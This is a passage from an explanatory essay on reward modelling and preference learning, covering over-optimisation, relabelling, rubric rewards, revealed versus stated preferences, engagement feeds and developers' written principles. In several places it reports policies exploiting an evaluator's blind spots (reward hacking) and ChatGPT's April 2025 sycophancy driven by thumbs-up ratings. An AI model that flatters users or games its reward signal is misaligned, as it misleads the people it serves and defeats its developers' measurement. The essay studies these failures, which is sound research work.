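The spread here is the standard deviation of the errors across the planner's candidate plans. When the planner picks the single best of 256 plans, √χ² is about 16, so the learned reward would have to rise by about 16 times that spread to guarantee a true gain.

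In the robot experiments, switching to chi-squared weights raised the hard-search score from 262 to 364 on the cheetah but lowered it from 356 to 303 on the hopper. With human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 10 runs. The two penalties gave similar results at the same distance from the starting policy, so chi-squared seems to help mainly by keeping the policy closer to that starting point.

**Stopping early.** A developer could then choose the distance directly, as with the data-dependent KL budgets. Bakshi and Bose's cautious planner does this using a trusted ranking of candidate plans. When that ranking came from the true reward, the robot opened the drawer in all 50 runs, even with the reward model trained on human labels. In that case, though, the planner did not search at all, and it scored 852, compared with 898 for simply running the imitation policy.

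People are a less reliable source of trusted rankings. When the reward model's own labeller did the ranking, the planner searched too hard, partly because the labeller judged about 70% of the pairs to be ties, which left only the clearer pairs to test the reward model. Correcting for the ties raised the planner's successes from 5 out of 10 runs to all 10. But a person's rankings can't expose a bias that the person shares with the reward model.

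### Labelling what the system now does

Optimisation can lead the system to outputs that the original data never covered, and collecting fresh labels on those outputs addresses this problem more directly. In the drawer task, collecting half of the 500 labels this way had already helped. Adding the cautious ensemble then raised the score under hard search from 834 to 975, with success in all 10 runs. That was about as good as collecting 2,000 labels in advance, and better than the imitation policy.

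Relabelling can also reveal a value that earlier comparisons missed. Once the assistant starts booking 20-hour layovers, travellers who compare those bookings with others will show that they mind waiting, but by then at least one traveller will have sat through such a layover.

Human labels are expensive, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model during training without them. They feed it the policy's internal activity and retrain a small part of the reward model at every step. This increased the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, by 5.2–8.0%. But each update uses comparisons between the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. If it wrongly scored a flattering answer highest, the update would reinforce the mistake. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, warn that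 policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots.

Users' ordinary behaviour is another cheap source of labels, if developers can interpret it. Suppose 80% of people like an assistant's factual answers and 80% like its casual chat, but people copy 60% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat they like. The copying rates are then 48% and 4%, and a naive reward model would wrongly score the chat as disliked. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) correct for this by estimating separately whether a user liked an answer and whether the user would act on it. They tested the method on simulated feedback, and it corrects a distortion whose form they knew in advance. It would not correct for people copying an answer because it flatters them.

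Real human labels have the same limit. OpenAI partly blames ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 on thumbs-up ratings, which were fresh labels on the system's own answers. New labels fill gaps in the data, but the people who give them have the same biases as before.

### Writing the criteria down

A developer can write down good reasons for preferring an answer instead of looking for bad ones in people's choices. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list what should make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one criterion at a time, and they train the reward model on the resulting pairs.

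Crome, a method for training reward models, also teaches the model to ignore irrelevant qualities without anyone having to name them. It pairs two answers with a question unrelated to either and trains the reward model to score them equally. A good and a bad answer about tax are equally useless to someone asking about cats, so any remaining difference in their scores must come from something like length or style. But some qualities, such as not insulting the reader, matter whatever the question, and this training could teach the reward model to ignore them too.

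With one model that compares pairs of answers directly, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for an earlier method that also added training examples. On the safety questions, the score rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, the overall score rose less, from 83.5% to 85.5%, and the score on the harder chat questions fell by 3.3 points.

Crome uses written criteria to make training data, but a developer can also use a rubric as the reward itself, with a language model checking each response against it. This helps defend against learned biases, since nobody would write "prefer the flight listed first". A rubric can also include an unseen value, because a developer can write "avoid long layovers" without any data on layovers. If people's choices conflict with the stated aim, whoever writes the rubric has to decide which should count.

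A rubric's main weakness is that it omits whatever its author leaves out. For example, "the cheapest flight" is a rubric with price as its only criterion. Asking a language model to fill in the rest helps only partly, since the models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* missed most of the experts' reasons. Wang and colleagues' survey also includes rubric grading among the settings where a policy can learn to exploit its evaluator's blind spots.

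Rubrics also lose the trade-offs between criteria. Suppose a rubric gives one point for a fare under $550 and one for a layover under six hours. A $549 flight with a 5.9-hour layover gets both points, while a $560 non-stop flight gets only one, even though the traveller would pay over $130 to swap the first for the second. An optimiser will tend to find options that only just meet each requirement, like the first flight. Replacing the points with a price for each hour of waiting would fix this. People often leave such prices out when they describe what they want, but their choices can reveal them.

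## When statement and choice conflict, which should the system follow?

The traveller asks for the cheapest flight but, when booking alone, pays $100 more to avoid an extra 18 hours of waiting. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle what the traveller wants, so developers have to decide what should count. They could go by what people choose, say, or would endorse on reflection, or by the norms people have agreed for the system's role. Current models also differ on this. In Ellis and Huang's lotteries, Claude followed written instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did.

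The four views also lead to different answers in two other cases. In the first, a person asks a chatbot for an honest opinion about a quarrel with a friend, then gives a thumbs-up to whichever reply takes their side. In the second, a person has told a video app that they want to watch documentaries but has picked football clips every evening for a year.

### Follow the choices

Choosing means giving something up. The traveller paid $100 more to avoid the layover, while typing "cheapest" required no sacrifice. People also have tastes that they struggle to put into words but that their choices can reveal. A developer who follows choices also doesn't have to decide how other adults should spend their evenings.

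Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) trace the term to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. They add that recommender systems have largely dropped users' ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. As in Ellis and Huang's experiment, testing how well each predicts behaviour favours choices from the start.

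The economist Amartya Sen criticized inferring people's preferences from their choices in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose they both stay silent because of a moral code. An observer who infers preferences from behaviour alone would conclude that each prisoner prefers the longer of the two sentences available to him. In fact, both want to get out early but are following their moral code.

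*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears et al., 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices, from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. According to the paper, the two are likely to differ when people go along with a default, face a complicated decision, have little experience of it, have seen a lot of marketing, or must weigh the present against the future. An employee who stays at the savings rate their employer picked may have no view about saving. Autoplay in a video app combines a default with a trade-off between now and later, so a year of watching football clips is weaker evidence of the viewer's normative preferences than it looks.

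### More use, less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this worry in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one feed of posts. Each post is worth v on average to the reflective self and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. After each post, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more, so the user gets something out of 1/(1 − q) posts on average. But each post also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, and then the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.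 Once the reflective self has had enough, the user stays for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of these costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases together gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self can anticipate this, so the user never opens the app if the average benefit would be negative. Here is what happens as p rises when v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

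| Moreishness (p) | Posts per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

When a platform makes its posts more moreish, use doubles and then collapses. The platform can't predict the collapse from its records, because they contain session lengths but not benefits to the user. If it had instead kept p at zero and raised q to 0.9 by making the posts interesting for longer, sessions would also have averaged ten posts, but each session would have been worth 10 to the user instead of nothing.

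Moreish content isn't always bad for people. If v rises by the same amount as p, the benefit grows at first and peaks at about 6.5, when sessions average a little over six posts. It falls back to zero by the time sessions average 14.5 posts. The platform in this model is trying to make users happy, but it fails because it measures happiness by use.

Someone who defends relying on choices could object that Kleinberg and colleagues assume the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which is partly what is in dispute. They could also reply that the platform is looking at the wrong choices, since subscribing to a channel or deleting an account is usually more deliberate than letting the next clip play. This second reply is good, but deliberate choices can be uninformative. In the model, the decision to come back shows only that the benefit is above zero, because the user returns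 as readily for a benefit of 1 as for 5.

The platform may also have caused some of the choices it learns from. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which recommendations change people's behavior, which in turn changes what they like. After a year of football clips, the viewer may like football more than before.

### Follow the statements

Statements let people ask for help in resisting their own habits. A host who goes only by what a guest eats will keep serving chips to a guest who has asked for them to be taken away. People can also hold a system to what they told it. A viewer who asked for documentaries can see whether the system recommends any and complain if it doesn't, but would struggle to check a reward function fitted to a year of viewing.

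*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared what people said they wanted with what a feed gave them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting what the user would do, such as reply, share or linger. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

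Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But participants rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The political tweets it chose expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side.

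Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. So ranking by stated preference could leave people seeing more of what they already believe.

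The experiment may exaggerate this drawback. The ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The ranking also used only people's answers about individual tweets. Someone can say no to each tweet from an opponent and still want a feed that shows both sides.

Milli and colleagues also tested a simple fix, using hostility to break ties between tweets that users wanted equally. The feed then contained much less hostility towards the other side, without showing people more tweets from their own. But the researchers added this rule without any user asking for it.

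### Follow what people would endorse on reflection

Distinguishing a "tacit value" from a "tacit bias" already favours the person's reflective judgement, because the distinction depends on whether they would endorse the influence. This is why the booking assistant should learn the traveller's dislike of layovers and ignore their habit of picking the first flight listed.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their preferences. Franklin and colleagues call these meta-preferences, and give the example of people with sexist or racist instincts who wish they didn't have them. A feed that learned those instincts from its users' clicks would cater to instincts they reject.

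But what people endorse depends on how they reflect. Theories of this kind usually ask what a person would want with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel their true preferences come out in the emotional parts of their lives, and the football viewer may be one of them.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise a further difficulty about people whose preferences really change. Someone may practise an art form to learn to appreciate it, or may stop wanting things because they were never available. The new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones, so asking what the person would want with more information doesn't show which to serve. A system that serves whichever preferences the person has now may also change them.

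Franklin and colleagues would let people's own meta-preferences determine what counts as good reflection. They add that a weak wish to be different shouldn't automatically override a strong desire. The same difficulty then arises for meta-preferences, but people can often give useful answers about those, such as "ignore whatever I ask for after midnight".

A developer can defend almost any booking by claiming that the traveller would approve after enough thought. The traveller can test that claim only if the assistant shows its plan before acting and accepts a refusal.

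### Follow norms agreed for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should follow the standards for its role rather than anyone's preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. On this view, choices and statements are evidence about how to meet those standards. The researchers think RLHF already works this way, because OpenAI's annotators judged answers against standards such as truthfulness rather than reporting what they personally enjoyed reading.

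Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that stays uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It treats the person's values as sometimes more important than an immediate request, and it won't harm others on the person's behalf. The interests of outsiders are the strongest reason to prefer this view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Users' choices would probably show the same preference, but the copyright holders would still have a complaint, and an agreed norm could give them a veto.

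Some evidence suggests that adding a norm need not make a product worse. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment covering roughly 20 million posts. One feed gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to constructive dialogue. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

However, people may never agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can use norms people would accept if they did negotiate. They add that when a system barely affects outsiders, different users can have systems that behave differently, and that people will find it easier to agree on principles than on a scale for ranking everyone's interests. The appeal to imagined negotiations is the weakest of these replies, because whoever guesses the outcome can guess in their own favour. Publishing the norms helps a little. OpenAI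 argues that people need to understand why an AI system treats them as it does so that they can question it, but being able to question a rule is much weaker than having agreed to it.

Norms can also leave the original problem unsolved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. They list travel planning among the narrow tasks where people willingly trade cost against comfort and a single reward function is adequate. Even there, someone has to decide whether to fit the reward function to the traveller's request or to their bookings.

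### What developers have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on written principles as well as on people's choices. Anthropic's main document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It asks Claude to look beyond the immediate request to the goal behind it, and to respect "background desiderata", standards that users might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. For example, a programmer who wants a bug fixed probably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language.

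Askell and colleagues come close to the reflection view on long-term interests. They want Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing, and they accept reliance on Claude that the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get different help. They rule out flattery and want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. They also insist on users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

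The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec is similar. OpenAI tells its models to consider plausible unstated goals and to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would, including, without evidence to the contrary, a weak preference for truth, kindness and self-actualization. The assistant may push back on a request that seems to go against the user's interests, but it must respect the user's final decision.

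OpenAI is stricter about acting on such guesses. An assistant can suggest ways to repair a relationship with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. It also may not go beyond the agreed scope of a task, even if that seems best for the user.

One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the traveller's case. A user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. This turns unstated objectives into stated ones while the user can still object, although it won't reveal assumptions the assistant hasn't identified.

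Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Lambert adds that companies keep their training private, so outsiders can't check how closely the annotators' choices or the finished model match the written principles.

### Three people, four answers

| What the system follows | The traveller | The user in a quarrel | The football viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | Flight A: $600, 2-hour layover | Takes the user's side | Football |
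| Statements | Flight B: $500, 20-hour layover | Gives an honest opinion | Documentaries |
| Reflection | A, unless the traveller sees comfort as a temptation | Probably gives an honest opinion | Depends on how the viewer would reflect |
| Norms of the role | Explains the difference and asks | Gives an honest opinion that is fair to the friend | Offers both and lets the viewer decide |

The traveller's case is the easiest, because one question usually resolves it: "This flight saves $100 but adds 18 hours in an airport. Do you still want it?" The answer separates a traveller who is trying to save money from one who forgot about layovers. If the traveller doesn't answer, OpenAI advises minimising irreversible costs, which favours whichever ticket is refundable.

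In the quarrel example, three of the answers imply that the system shouldn't follow the user's choices, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o is a good reason to agree. But the three might not agree for a different user. Following statements favours honesty only because this user asked for it, and another might write "just tell me I was right". Some people might prefer comfort to criticism even after careful thought. The norms of the role are the most reliable guide here, because the friend also has a stake in how the quarrel ends and can't rate the system's reply.

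The football viewer may sincerely want to watch documentaries but give in to temptation every evening, or may only think that a serious person ought to want them. The app could offer to lock the football clips until a documentary has played. If the viewer accepts, and is still glad a month later, that is decent evidence that the ideal is real. If the viewer refuses, those who trust choices will conclude that the ideal never meant much, while those who trust statements will conclude that the viewer gave in to temptation again. Another year of viewing won't settle the disagreement. Both sides could also be wrong, because a person can value an ideal for years without being ready to live by it.

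Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should stay agnostic about a choice this hard and help the person make it. That works for an assistant that can wait for an answer, but the video app has to choose what to show at the top of the screen tonight.
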